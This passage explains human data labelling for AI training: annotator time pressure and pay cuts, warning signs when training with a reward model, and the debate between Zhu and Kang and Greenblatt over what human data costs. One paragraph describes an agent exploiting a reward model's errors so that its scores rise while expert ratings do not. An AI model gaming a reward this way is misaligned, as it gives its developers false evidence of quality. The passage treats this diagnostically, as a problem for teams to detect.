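Time pressure can also make the records used for budgeting inaccurate. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a 2026 magazine feature, reposted under the Chinese title *你可能會是下個目標* ("You may be the next target"). One, a retail expert, had to write requests that an AI model would fail. Her target time fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the software that tracked her time and asked chatbots to help write the requests, which the company forbade.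 Another worker turned the tracker off while he read instructions and kept working unpaid when he exceeded the target time.

Although that project recorded a 56% cut in the cost of a task, the client was paying expert rates for text partly written by a chatbot, and the tracked times were too short to use in planning the next project. A team can guard against this by paying for overruns during the pilot and asking annotators afterwards whether they had enough time.

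Dzieza describes a video-tagging project with about 5,000 workers that ended early, then reopened as the same job with pay cut from $21 to $16 an hour. Experienced annotators may leave after such a cut, and the labels from before and after it may follow different standards, so a project that cuts pay should compare the two sets before combining them.

The most serious warning sign is a reward model that keeps improving while expert ratings of the agent's work don't. Either the labels reflect something other than quality, such as length, or the agent is exploiting the reward model's errors. New labels on the agent's latest work can help with the second problem but probably not the first, so the team should stop buying labels until experts have read a sample and identified the cause.

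### What human data costs the industry

Estimates of how much human data matters to the largest AI developers appear to conflict. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang calculated that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train leading models in 2024. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that AI progress would slow by less than 25% if each company could spend only about $100 million a year on human experts to label or write individual pieces of data.

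Zhu and Kang compared the total estimated revenue of the main labelling companies, such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the computing cost of the final training runs for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B. Their ratio of revenue to computing cost is higher because they counted everything the labelling companies sold, to any buyer and for any purpose, and left out the experiments before each final run and the cost of building data centres.

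Zhu and Kang also worked through two smaller cases. Training SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, took $360 of computing and 600 examples. They priced the examples at $100 each, or $60,000 in total, which is 167 times the computing cost. For the model MiniMax-M1, they priced 140,000 training examples at $14 million, against $500,000 of computing. The $100 is an assumption, and the $14 million is what the examples would have cost if people had labelled them all, so it doesn't show what the company spent. But Zhu and Kang point out that labels would still cost more than computing in both cases at $10 each.

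Greenblatt compares spending on labels with a much larger total that includes researchers' pay and the computing used for experiments. He counts only direct payments for individual pieces of data as spending on labels, and includes research into better ways of producing or selecting data in the larger total.

Both could be right. Suppose a company spends $100 million on its final training run, $310 million on human data, $2 billion on computing for experiments and $1 billion on researchers. Its human data costs 3.1 times as much as the final run but only 9% of the total. Capping human data at $100 million would free $210 million, enough to buy about a tenth more computing for experiments, which would make up for some of the lost labels.

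The cap would probably affect the largest developers today. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. If six of them shared that equally, each would pay Mercor alone about $186 million a year. A recruiting company's guide, *Data Annotator Recruiting for AI Labs*, puts each leading developer's spending on human data at roughly $1 billion a year, but it credits the number to TIME by way of micro1, which sells such data. If that number is right, Greenblatt's claim is a strong one, because his cap would remove nine-tenths of the spending.

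Zhu and Kang expect high-quality human data to become the bottleneck for AI progress if costs keep rising, while Greenblatt expects AI models to take over more of data production. He argues that most labelling needs decent general judgement rather than more expertise than the model has, and that skills carry over between subjects. He notes, for example, that Anthropic doesn't seem to hire many mathematicians to label data, yet its models keep getting better at mathematics.

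Neither side has measured what would happen if the spending stopped, and the 25% is Greenblatt's own judgement. Results from cheap synthetic labels for everyday chat answers and summaries support his view. Results in mathematics do too, but mathematics is an unusually easy case because a program can check many of the answers. The TASTE results on research proposals are evidence against his view, because even the best model was a poor judge of work that no program could check.
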